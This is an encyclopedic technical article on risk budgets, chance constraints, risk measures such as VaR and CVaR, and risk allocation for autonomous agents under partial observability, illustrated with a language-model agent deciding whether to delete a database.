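# Situation-Dependent Risk Budgets for Autonomous Agents Acting Under Partial Observability

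## What is a risk budget?

A risk budget is a limit on the total risk that an autonomous agent may take over a task or a period, measured as, for example, probability of failure or expected loss. Engineers set such limits where every useful plan carries some risk, as when a spacecraft lands on rocky ground or an aircraft passes near a storm. Many of these agents work under partial observability, meaning that their evidence about the world is incomplete or noisy, so they can only estimate how dangerous an action is. Researchers have recently proposed risk budgets for language-model agents as well, in which a language model chooses actions such as commands, tool calls and messages.

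A language-model agent might have the task of deleting a data set from the test copy of a company's database. It has an open connection to a server. From the evidence so far, it assigns probability 0.95 to the server holding the test copy and 0.05 to it holding the live database that customers use. The delete command works the same way on both, but on the live database it would destroy data the company needs. The agent can delete now, look for more evidence, or stop and ask a person. Deleting now carries a 5 percent chance of destroying the live data, and somebody has to set the limit that determines whether that risk is acceptable.

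### The planning problem

The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. The agent is whatever chooses the actions. The state is everything about the world that matters to the task. In this example, the state is which database the server holds and whether its data still exist. For each state and action, the model specifies a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent never sees the state. After each action it receives an observation, such as the server's name or the number of rows in a table, and the probability of each observation depends on the state. A server called "staging" probably holds the test copy, although somebody may have misnamed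 it.

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over possible states, given everything it has done and observed. In the example, the belief is 0.95 for the test copy and 0.05 for the live database. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that acting on the most probable state alone is not enough in general. An agent that treated 0.95 as certainty would delete at once, with no reason to look up the server's name first. A POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, because most actions do some of both. The robot in their paper can learn that it has entered a dead end by crashing into the wall, and an agent that deletes live data will probably learn of its mistake when people complain.

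A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history or belief. In the example, one policy is to read the server's name, delete if the probability of the test copy then exceeds 0.999, and otherwise ask a person.

The failure event is the outcome the budget is meant to limit, in this case the deletion of live data. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), a planning method for POMDPs, defines failure as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of state-action pairs. This definition suits the example because the set can include "live database, delete" and exclude "test copy, delete", even though the agent types the same command in both cases.

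A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of a failure event stay at or below a stated bound $\Delta$. With it, the general problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,b_0\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}\big[(s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{F}\ \text{for some }t\,\big|\,b_0\big]\le\Delta$$

Starting from the belief $b_0$, the planner picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose chance of ever causing a failure is at most $\Delta$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The probability in the constraint is the policy's execution risk, and $\Delta$ is the risk budget. A budget of 0.01 rules out deleting at once but allows policies that look first. A budget of 0.1 permits deleting at once, and a planner may well do so if looking takes time, since it gets no reward for leaving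 part of the budget unused.

One task can have several risk budgets. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small passenger aircraft that is allowed up to a 1 percent chance of missing its scheduled stops but only up to a 0.0001 percent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

The words "for some $t$" make the constraint a budget for the whole task, which is stricter than a limit on each action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer networks, limits an agent's tool calls, text processed, time and risk. The first three limits apply to running totals, but the risk limit applies to each write action separately and caps the probability that the action breaks a rule. If an agent makes twenty independent writes with a 1 percent risk each, each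 one meets a 1 percent limit, but the chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the same gap in a controlled study of fleets of language-model agents that move money or delete data. Checking one action at a time let a fleet exceed its total risk limit by a factor of up to 48. Tracking cumulative risk kept every run within the limit as long as the system had counted each action's risk correctly, which Mohammadi considers the main unsolved problem.

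Chance constraints are older than POMDP planning. In the 1950s, Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a schedule for making and storing heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) addressed that problem, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out the general method. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) later reported that the team had first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. They gave this up because weather is not an adversary, and because the company's policy of meeting all demand had failed several times. They wanted a rule that would hold almost always. Robot planners adopted the idea much later. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) planned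 vehicle paths that kept the probability of colliding, or of leaving a permitted region, below a threshold. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) combined the constraint with the POMDP and gave an algorithm for the problem stated above.

### Three kinds of situation-dependence

A risk budget can depend on the situation in three ways, because the remaining budget, the estimated risk of an action, and the tolerance for risk can each change while an agent works.

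The remaining budget is the risk budget minus the risk of the actions already taken. Suppose an agent has several data sets to delete under a total budget of 0.05, and its first two deletions carried risks of 0.02 and 0.015. It has 0.015 left, so it must now refuse a deletion with a risk of 0.02, even though it accepted an equally risky one earlier. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies this kind of check to language-model agents. Before each step, the system compares the step's estimated risk with the remaining budget and looks for a different action if the step would exceed it. The difficult part is deciding how much to subtract for each step.

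The estimated risk of an action changes whenever the agent's belief changes, even if the budget stays fixed. For a single action, Moss and colleagues compute this risk by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which the action would count as a failure. For the delete command, it is the probability that the server holds the live database. A reassuring server name lowers this probability, and an unexpectedly large number of customer records raises it. The estimate can also worsen as time passes. For example, an underwater vehicle that grows less sure of its position runs a higher risk when it passes the same rock late in its mission. Estimating risk accurately requires a sound statistical model of how the agent's observations relate to the true state, and careful accounting can't make up for a bad model.

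Tolerance is the amount of risk that the people responsible are willing to accept, and it can vary with what is at stake. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) describes a vehicle that collects samples in the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Under a low fixed bound, the vehicle stays far from obstacles even when the best samples lie beside them, whereas under a high fixed bound it goes close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. The paper therefore replaces the constant $\Delta$ with a function of the expected reward. The function never decreases as the reward rises, but each further unit of reward justifies less additional risk than the one before. In the database example, an operator might accept more risk if the data set contained leaked passwords and had to be removed within the hour. How much more is a judgement about values, which no observation of the server can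 settle. An agent free to make that judgement alone could justify almost any action by rating its task as important.

An agent should treat these three quantities separately, because an error in one is hard to correct by adjusting another. An agent that has just confirmed it is on the test copy should lower its risk estimate and leave its tolerance unchanged. An urgent deadline may be a reason to accept a more dangerous deletion, but it does not make the deletion safer.

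### Penalties and lists of forbidden actions

Designers can limit an agent's risk more simply by subtracting a fixed penalty from its reward for each failure or by forbidding certain actions.

A penalty works well when the designer knows how much harm a failure would do. If the company can restore its live data from a backup with a day's work, the designer can enter that loss in the reward and let the agent weigh it against the benefit of acting. Such an agent will accept more risk when more is at stake, without needing a rule to do so. However, a penalty does not guarantee a limit on the probability of failure, as Ono, Williams and Blackmore note. The designer has to pick a penalty, solve the problem, and then compute how often the resulting policy fails. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) reports that a high penalty tends to make the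 agent too cautious, while a low one leaves the risk high.

For some problems, no penalty for failure leads the agent to the right choice. Suppose the agent has three options. Leaving the data in place has no reward and no risk. Deleting it after a slow manual review has an expected reward of 15, because most of the benefit is gone by the time the review ends, and a failure probability of 0.01. Deleting it at once has an expected reward of 100 and a failure probability of 0.05. Under a risk budget of 0.01, the agent should choose the review. If a penalty $M$ replaces the budget, the options score $0$, $15-0.01M$ and $100-0.05M$. Deleting at once scores highest when $M$ is below 2000, and leaving the data in place scores highest when $M$ is above 2000, so no value of $M$ makes the agent choose the review. Ayton and Williams give a similar example, in which the permitted risk rises with the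 reward.

The example assumes that the agent may not choose its actions at random. An agent that deleted immediately with probability 0.2, and otherwise did nothing, would have an expected reward of 20 and a failure probability of exactly 0.01. On paper this is better than the review, but few operators would want their database run that way. Ayton and Williams look only for deterministic policies, partly because these are easier to interpret and repeat.

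The same kind of gap appears in larger problems. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) simulated landings on real Martian terrain with a planner that searches for a penalty large enough to satisfy a chance constraint. The planned risk was 0.99 percent under a bound of 1 percent, but only 0.016 percent under a bound of 0.1 percent. As the penalty grew, the best landing site switched from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles around it, and no penalty produced a risk in between. Penalties can thus help a planner compute a plan that meets an explicit bound, though part of the budget may go unused.

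Penalties are also hard to tune when the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. In one comparison, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) penalised agents for stepping into lava. When the penalty was subtracted directly from the reward, even the smallest nonzero weight tested, 0.01 on a scale up to 1, brought visits to the lava close to their minimum, so a designer could not have used the weight to get a moderate amount of caution. Moss and colleagues tested their planner against one that used penalties between 10 and 1000, on a task where the agent must find a location from noisy position readings. Given a target failure probability of 0.01, their planner balanced reward and safety better than the penalised one and had a measured failure rate of 0.01. However, that rate came from 100 trials, which is few for checking a target that low, and its standard error was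 as large as the estimate.

A list of forbidden actions requires no probabilities. A filter that blocks every delete command works even if the agent's beliefs are badly wrong, and it may be the better tool for outcomes that nobody would accept at any odds. In the running example, though, the filter would also block the task. The designer could instead forbid only the deletion of live data, but the agent cannot see which data are live. A strict reading of the rule would then forbid deletion whenever there is any doubt, which is nearly always. Ono, Williams and Blackmore make a similar point about aircraft, where a large enough gust is always possible, so passengers have to accept some risk and can only ask for a limit on it.

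A budget in units of probability treats all failures as equally bad. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, in *Management Science*, compared chance constraints with a method that includes the cost of corrective action, and judged them "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The objection is a strong one in the database example, where deleting the live data may set the company back an afternoon if it has a good backup, but may put it out of business if it doesn't. A 1 percent limit on the probability of deletion is the same with or without a backup, whereas a budget in units of expected loss, or of the average loss in the worst outcomes, would be far stricter without one.

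## How should the risk of a plan be measured?

Whether one plan is riskier than another can depend on the risk measure, the function that turns a plan's possible losses and their probabilities into a single number. Suppose plan A loses 1 with probability 0.1, plan B loses 100 with probability 0.001, and both otherwise lose nothing. For the agent with the delete command, the losses might be hours of staff time, where plan A may wipe a scratch table that somebody has to rebuild and plan B may wipe customer records. The two plans compare differently under two standard technical meanings of "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that the oldest quantitative meaning is the probability of an unwanted event, which makes A a hundred times riskier. Many disciplines now use expected loss, which entered risk analysis with a reactor safety study in 1975, and by that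 measure the plans are equally risky.

### The main risk measures

Let $L$ be the loss from a plan. If every loss counts as a failure, the failure probability is $\Pr[L>0]$, which doesn't depend on how large the losses are. The expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[L]$, is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, so a likely small loss and an unlikely large one can have the same expected loss.

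Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{z:\Pr[L>z]\le\alpha\}$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, VaR is 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B, because B incurs a loss in only 0.1 percent of cases. B's VaR would still be 0 if that loss were a billion, since VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold. A limit on VaR is a form of chance constraint. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\le 0$ is equivalent to requiring $\Pr[L>0]\le\alpha$.

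Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

For plan A, every outcome in the worst 1 percent is a loss of 1, so the average is 1. For plan B, a tenth of the worst 1 percent is a loss of 100 and the rest is no loss, so the average is 10. The choice of $\alpha$ matters, because at $\alpha=0.1$ both plans have a CVaR of 1. When the chance of any loss is below $\alpha$, CVaR is the expected loss divided by $\alpha$, and *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that it then moves exactly with the mean. CVaR ignores outcomes outside the tail and the spread of losses within it, so a plan that loses 10 with probability 0.01 gets the same score as plan B.

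Some texts define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss reaches VaR. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, warns that this equals the average over the worst outcomes only under suitable conditions, such as a continuous distribution. He keeps the name CVaR for the conditional formula and calls the average "expected shortfall". The two differ for Plan B, whose VaR is 0. Every loss is at least 0, so the conditional formula returns the ordinary mean of 0.1. Plan A still scores 1, so the ranking reverses. Planners often work from a finite set of samples, which gives a discrete distribution, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for that case.

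The entropic measure weights losses exponentially:

$$\rho_\gamma(L)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big]$$

The parameter $\gamma>0$ sets the degree of caution. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) shows that the measure approaches the expected loss as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero and the worst possible loss as $\gamma$ grows. The measure uses the whole distribution, though one large loss can outweigh all the others. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases plan B's risk from 0.17 to about 31, while plan A's barely changes.

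A spectral measure lets the designer choose how much weight each part of the distribution receives:

$$\rho_\phi(L)=\int_0^1\phi(p)\,\mathrm{VaR}_p(L)\,dp$$

Here $p$ runs from the worst outcomes to the best, and the weights $\phi(p)$ are never negative, never increase and integrate to 1. CVaR is the special case with equal weight inside the tail and none outside. A designer who also cares about everyday losses could put half the weight on the expected loss and half on CVaR. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* uses a spectral measure for language-model agents. The weights depend on an outcome's rank, not its size, so a loss that would ruin the company counts only in proportion to its amount.

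| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Riskier plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.1 | 0.001 | A |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | equal |
| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 0 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 | B |
| Entropic, $\gamma=0.01$ | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |
| Spectral, half mean and half CVaR | 0.55 | 5.05 | B |

### The coherence axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk and called any measure that satisfies them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone add two more and argue that a robot's risk measure should satisfy all six. They imagine a government agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it might cause. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk, so costs must be expressed in money. In this setting, the axioms are rules that any sensible agency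 would follow when setting the deposit.

Monotonicity requires that if one plan's cost is at least as high as another's in every outcome, its risk must be at least as high too. Many roboticists measure risk as the expected cost plus a multiple of the variance, which breaks this rule. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely outcomes with one that has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never has a higher cost than the second, but its mean plus variance is higher (3.75 against about 3.44) because its costs vary more.

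Translation invariance means that adding the same cost $c$ to every outcome raises the risk by $c$. If the agent must pay a fixed fee of 2 to use the server, the deposit should rise by 2. Failure probability lacks this property because it has no monetary unit.

Under positive homogeneity, multiplying every loss by the same factor multiplies the risk by that factor. Majumdar and Pavone justify this as a change of units, such as from dollars to cents. Föllmer and Weber object that an acceptable position would then stay acceptable at any scale. A company that can absorb a loss of 100 may not survive a loss of 10,000, so raising the actual stakes a hundredfold could reasonably raise the risk more than a hundredfold. Under the entropic measure with $\gamma=0.01$, plan A's risk grows about 158-fold when its possible loss grows from 1 to 100.

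Subadditivity requires that the risk of two plans together be no more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose the agent runs delete commands on two servers, and each command has an independent 0.8 percent chance of destroying data worth 100. At the 1 percent level, the VaR of each command is 0. But the chance that at least one destroys data is about 1.6 percent, so the VaR of the pair is 100. A system that checked the VaR of each command separately would find no risk in either. CVaR is 80 for each command and about 101 for the pair, well under their sum of 160, so adding the CVaRs of the parts gives a safe upper limit. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) has a similar financial example, where two positions with a CVaR of 800 each have a combined CVaR of 1000.

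Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity suits low-level control. They describe a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of its torso's lean and its gaze error. The robot cannot do one of these tasks without the other, so it is unclear what the risk of each task alone would mean.

Comonotone additivity requires that when losses rise and fall together, their combined risk equals the sum of their individual risks. If both delete commands go to the same server, and that server has a 0.8 percent chance of being the live one, either both commands destroy data or neither does. The CVaR of the pair is then exactly 160.

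The last axiom, law invariance, gives equal risk to any two plans with the same distribution of losses, whatever events produce those losses. It therefore treats a 5 percent chance of failure from bad luck the same as a 5 percent chance from ignorance. This makes the axiom more doubtful for an agent that acts on a belief, though it seems harmless when the events are sunny and rainy weather.

The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the spectral measures, which are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. VaR fails only subadditivity, but that defect was serious enough in finance that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk. Recent research in planning and reinforcement learning uses CVaR more than any other risk measure, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*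 (2023).

The axioms rule out some poor measures but don't determine how cautious an agent should be. Expected loss satisfies all six, although it gives plans A and B the same score. The worst possible loss also satisfies them, but a self-driving car that minimized it would never drive. Majumdar and Pavone also accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, so their argument applies mainly to tasks where failures differ in size.

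### The objection from expected utility

Expected-utility theorists doubt that an agent needs a separate risk measure. They think the agent should assign each outcome a utility and choose the plan with the highest expected utility. If losing 100 is more than a hundred times as bad as losing 1, plan B has lower expected utility than plan A, and no reference to tails is needed. *Risk*, a lecture chapter, argues that if utility measures how desirable something is all things considered, maximising expected utility just means choosing an act that one desires at least as much as any other. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* gives the more familiar argument that others can exploit an agent whose preferences break certain axioms. The disputed axiom is independence, which requires that if one plan is better than another, it stays better when each has the same chance of being replaced by the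 same third option.

CVaR violates this axiom. If plan B's loss is 90 instead of 100, its CVaR at the 1 percent level is 9, while plan A's is 1. Suppose the agent must submit one of the plans to a reviewer who approves one request in ten at random, and a rejected plan loses nothing. Before the reviewer decides, plan A loses 1 with probability 0.01 and has a CVaR of 1, while plan B loses 90 with probability 0.0001 and has a CVaR of 0.9. Based on CVaR, the agent should therefore submit plan B, but once the request is approved, plan B's CVaR is again 9, far above plan A's 1. Rankings based on other tail measures can also reverse over time.

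Defenders of risk measures reply that a utility function is a clumsy way to express caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110, they must also refuse an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any amount, however large (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility avoids this by letting a person give extra weight to worse outcomes, much as a spectral measure does. Evidence about how people choose gives limited support to either side. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together and found that, for most subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic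 requirements such as transitivity.

The two approaches overlap very little. Föllmer and Weber report that a monotone, translation-invariant measure that also ranks plans by expected utility must be entropic, with expected loss as the limiting case. Adding positive homogeneity leaves only expected loss. A designer can still combine the two approaches, and *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) suggests maximising utility under a CVaR constraint. Such a constraint suits a risk budget, which the agent's owner imposes. It does not remove the inconsistency, though, because a CVaR limit of 1 would permit the modified plan B before the approval and forbid it afterwards.

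### Chance and ignorance

The 5 percent risk in the database example could have several sources. The agent may know it is on the test server, but a software fault makes one delete command in twenty delete live data too. This is chance in the world, or aleatory uncertainty. Or the command may work as intended, but the agent does not know which server it has reached. This is ignorance of the state. The agent may also be ignorant of the right model, for example if it derived the 5 percent from a guess about how often staff misname servers, when the true figure could be 1 percent or 20 percent. Both kinds of ignorance are epistemic uncertainty.

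For a single deletion, all of these can produce the same distribution of losses, so a law-invariant measure gives them the same risk. They still call for different actions, because looking up more records can show which server the agent is on but doesn't reduce the chance of a random fault. The difference grows when the agent repeats the action. Twenty deletions with independent faults have a 64 percent chance of destroying live data at least once, while twenty deletions on one server of uncertain identity have a 5 percent chance of all destroying live data. The expected number of harmful deletions is one in both cases.

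Ignorance of the model is the hardest kind of uncertainty to express as a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk notes that probabilities are strictly known only in textbook cases such as fair dice. It contrasts a failure rate based on a component's long service record with an expert's estimate for a new type of component, and says the estimate needs continual updating. An agent that considers failure rates of 1 and 9 percent equally likely will report 5 percent, the same number it would report for a 5 percent rate established over years of use.

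Coherent measures offer some protection against wrong probabilities, because each equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at the 1 percent level, the set contains every distribution that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 100. Raising plan B's probability of loss from 0.001 to 0.1 gives an expected loss of 10, which is the plan's CVaR. But the factor is the same whether the original probability was well tested or guessed.

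A designer can treat them differently by listing the plausible models and measuring a plan by its highest expected loss under any of them. The *Normative Theories* entry illustrates this rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black and yellow in unknown proportions. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both preferences, but the worst-case rule does. The entry adds that the rule seems too pessimistic and describes versions that give some weight to a best estimate. For the database agent, a list that included "the server is certainly live" would rule out deletion. If someone can bound how far the model is from the truth, *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows how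 to use the model's CVaR to bound the true CVaR.

### Estimating rare losses

Even after a risk measure is chosen, someone has to estimate its value, and rare losses seldom appear in tests. If an agent fails on average once in a million steps, a thousand one-step trials have a 99.9 percent chance of showing no failures. An agent that failed a hundred times as often would still have about a 90 percent chance of passing. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure.

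The usual way to estimate CVaR is to simulate many runs, sort them by loss and average the worst ones. With a thousand runs of plan B, the worst 1 percent is ten runs. The chance that no run contains a loss is 37 percent, and the estimate is then 0, which makes plan B look safer than plan A. The chance of exactly one loss is also 37 percent, and the estimate is then 10, the correct value. With two or more losses, the estimate is 20 or more. For plan A the estimate is almost always exactly 1. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense and CVaR is not, because CVaR is meant to respond to the tail.

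The number of samples needed grows quickly as the tail shrinks. According to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025), it is proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2 p)$ for a tail fraction $\beta$, a relative error $\varepsilon$ and a probability $p$ of missing that accuracy. Measuring the worst 1 percent to within 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes on the order of 200,000 runs, and measuring the worst 0.1 percent takes about two million. The paper instead uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from less extreme losses, which works if the tail is regular. That assumption is doubtful for the database agent, because its minor slips are little evidence of how often it would delete live data.

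Simulation also cannot correct a wrong model. *RCSP* (2026), a planning method for robots moving among obstacles, estimates tail risk by averaging the worst sampled futures. The paper proves that this estimate comes close to the true tail risk under the method's own model. If that model leaves out a kind of accident, the estimate will leave it out too, however many samples are drawn.

Testing language-model agents is especially expensive because each run takes several model calls. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* reduces the cost by restarting from chosen states and sampling what happens next, with more samples where uncertainty affects the CVaR estimate most. But it chooses those states from a short pilot, which can miss the rare outcome that matters. *READY or Not* (2026), on qualifying agents for use in companies, therefore requires an upper confidence limit on CVaR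 to fall within a tolerance fixed before testing. If there are too few runs to establish that limit, the correct verdict is insufficient evidence, and the company should not loosen the tolerance to let the agent pass.

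## How is a risk budget spent over a task?

A risk budget covers a whole task, but an agent acts one step at a time, so somebody has to decide how much of the budget each step may use. This is called risk allocation. Suppose the database agent has a budget of 0.01 and a script of twenty commands, eighteen that only read data and two that delete it. An equal split gives each command 0.0005. The reads cannot destroy anything, so the 0.009 allocated to them is wasted, and the two deletions share the remaining 0.001. A planner that allocated the whole budget to the deletions could accept a risk of 0.005 on each.

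### From one bound to many

Let $F_t$ be the event that step $t$ causes a failure. Boole's inequality relates the chance of any failure in $T$ steps to the risks of the separate steps:

$$\Pr[F_1\cup F_2\cup\dots\cup F_T]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr[F_t]$$

An outcome in which several steps fail counts once on the left and several times on the right, so the sum can overestimate the task's risk but never underestimate it. If each step's risk stays within a share $\Delta_t$, and the shares add up to at most $\Delta$, the whole task stays within $\Delta$, whether or not the failures are independent. Splitting the budget this way also makes planning much easier, because the planner can work with one step's risk at a time instead of a probability over entire histories.

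Adding up the step risks makes the agent somewhat too cautious. Twenty independent steps with a risk of 0.0005 each have a true total risk of 0.00995, so the sum of 0.01 is almost exact. The sum is far too high when every failure would have the same cause. In the earlier example of twenty deletions on one doubtful server, the step risks add up to 100 percent, but the true total is 5 percent. Under a budget of 10 percent, the sum would rule out the third deletion, although that deletion adds nothing to the chance of a failure event.

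Splitting the risk budget equally across steps makes the excess caution worse on long tasks. Wang and Gros (2021) show in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that, with equal shares, a mission of $N$ steps with a required safety probability $S$ needs a safety probability of at least $(N-1+S)/N$ at every step. For a 90 percent chance of a safe mission over 1,000 steps, each step has to be 99.99 percent safe. This nearly prohibits any risk at a single step, even though the operator accepted a 10 percent risk overall.

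### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use a racing car to explain why a risk budget is spent unevenly. The driver wants to finish quickly and keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. Since the car never goes exactly where the driver steers it, the planned path has to keep a safety margin from the walls. Narrowing that margin shortens the path much more at a corner than on a straight, where it saves almost nothing, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner.

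A step's share of the budget determines the width of its margin. If the car's sideways error has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a risk of at most $\Delta_t$ requires a distance of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\Delta_t)\,\sigma$ from the wall, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 0.001 requires about $3.09\sigma$, and a share of 0.01 about $2.33\sigma$. Once the shares are fixed, the problem is deterministic, and an ordinary path planner can solve it with the walls moved inwards by each step's margin.

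*Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) searches for good shares by solving that simpler problem repeatedly. For example, a budget of 0.01 split equally over five points along the track gives each point a starting share of 0.002. The planner finds the best path for these shares and checks where that path touches the safety margin. Suppose it touches only at the corner, so only the constraint there is active. At each of the other four points, the path stays well clear of the margin and the actual risk is 0.0001, so the constraint is inactive and most of the share is unused.

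The algorithm then lowers each inactive share part of the way towards the risk actually used. The new share is $\alpha$ times the old share plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the actual risk, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the four shares fall from 0.002 to 0.00105, which is still enough for the current path. This frees 0.0038, which the algorithm divides equally among the active constraints. Only the corner is active here, so its share rises to 0.0058 and its margin shrinks from $2.88\sigma$ to $2.52\sigma$. The planner solves the problem again with the new shares and can pass closer to the corner. The loop ends when the objective value stops improving, or when all constraints are active or all are inactive, since no risk can then be moved between constraints. Ayton and Levine (2016), in teaching notes also titled *Iterative Risk Allocation*, point out that the method works with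 any planner that can solve the problem for fixed shares.

The cost never rises from one round to the next, because the old path remains allowed after every transfer. Ono and Williams also prove that, for linear dynamics, normally distributed errors, a convex cost and a risk budget of at most 0.5, choosing the shares is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. Their algorithm can still miss the best allocation, because it stops when every constraint is active, even if the allocation is not optimal.

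In tests the shortfall was small. Using real depth data from Monterey Bay, Ono and Williams planned a path for an underwater vehicle that should stay close to the sea floor, with a budget of 0.05 for the probability of hitting it. An older method, which in effect spread the risk evenly, produced a plan with a failure probability below 0.00001 and an average height of 99.3. Iterative allocation used far more of the budget, with a failure probability of 0.037, and reduced the average height to 55.2. A third method, which optimised over random samples, reached 51.1, but its plan had a failure probability of 0.085, exceeding the budget. This method also took 481 seconds to plan 100 seconds of travel, against about 4 seconds for iterative allocation. On 237 random problems with the same budget, the method in the later paper had an average failure probability of 0.038 and a lower average cost than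 any of the four methods it was compared with.

These plans fix the controls in advance, whereas a real vehicle corrects its course as disturbances occur. Planning the corrections together with the risk shares is harder because the constraints then contain products of the two, which makes the problem nonconvex. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, note that the usual method, optimising one while holding the other fixed, may not converge even to a local optimum. They instead prepare a set of correction rules beforehand, and the solver selects one rule and the risk shares together.

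### The dual method

The landing planner of Ono and colleagues avoids explicit shares altogether. It puts a single multiplier $\lambda$ on risk and looks for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t I_t\Big]-\Delta\Big)$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$, and $I_t$ is 1 if the vehicle is in a forbidden state at that step and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of the $I_t$ is the sum of step risks from Boole's inequality. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary planning problem with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each failure, and dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from the last step. The result is a policy that responds to where the vehicle actually is. Risk goes wherever it saves more than $\lambda$ per unit, so the multiplier acts as a price.

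The algorithm still has to find the right $\lambda$. It first tries $\lambda=0$ and stops if that policy already meets the budget. It then computes the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, and reports that the problem has no solution if even this exceeds the budget. Otherwise it starts from two values of $\lambda$, one whose policy exceeds the budget and one whose policy meets it. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the risk, so Brent's method, a standard root-finding procedure, can narrow the interval between them. The algorithm returns the policy from the end that meets the budget. On Martian terrain with four million possible positions, the search took about 16 rounds and three minutes on average.

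A fixed penalty can leave part of the budget unused, as the Mars landings showed, but the resulting plan is worse than the best one by at most $\lambda$ times the unused budget. In the landing with a budget of 0.1 percent, 0.084 percent went unused and $\lambda$ was 801 metres of driving per failure, so the expected drive of about 645 metres was at most 0.67 metres longer than under the best plan.

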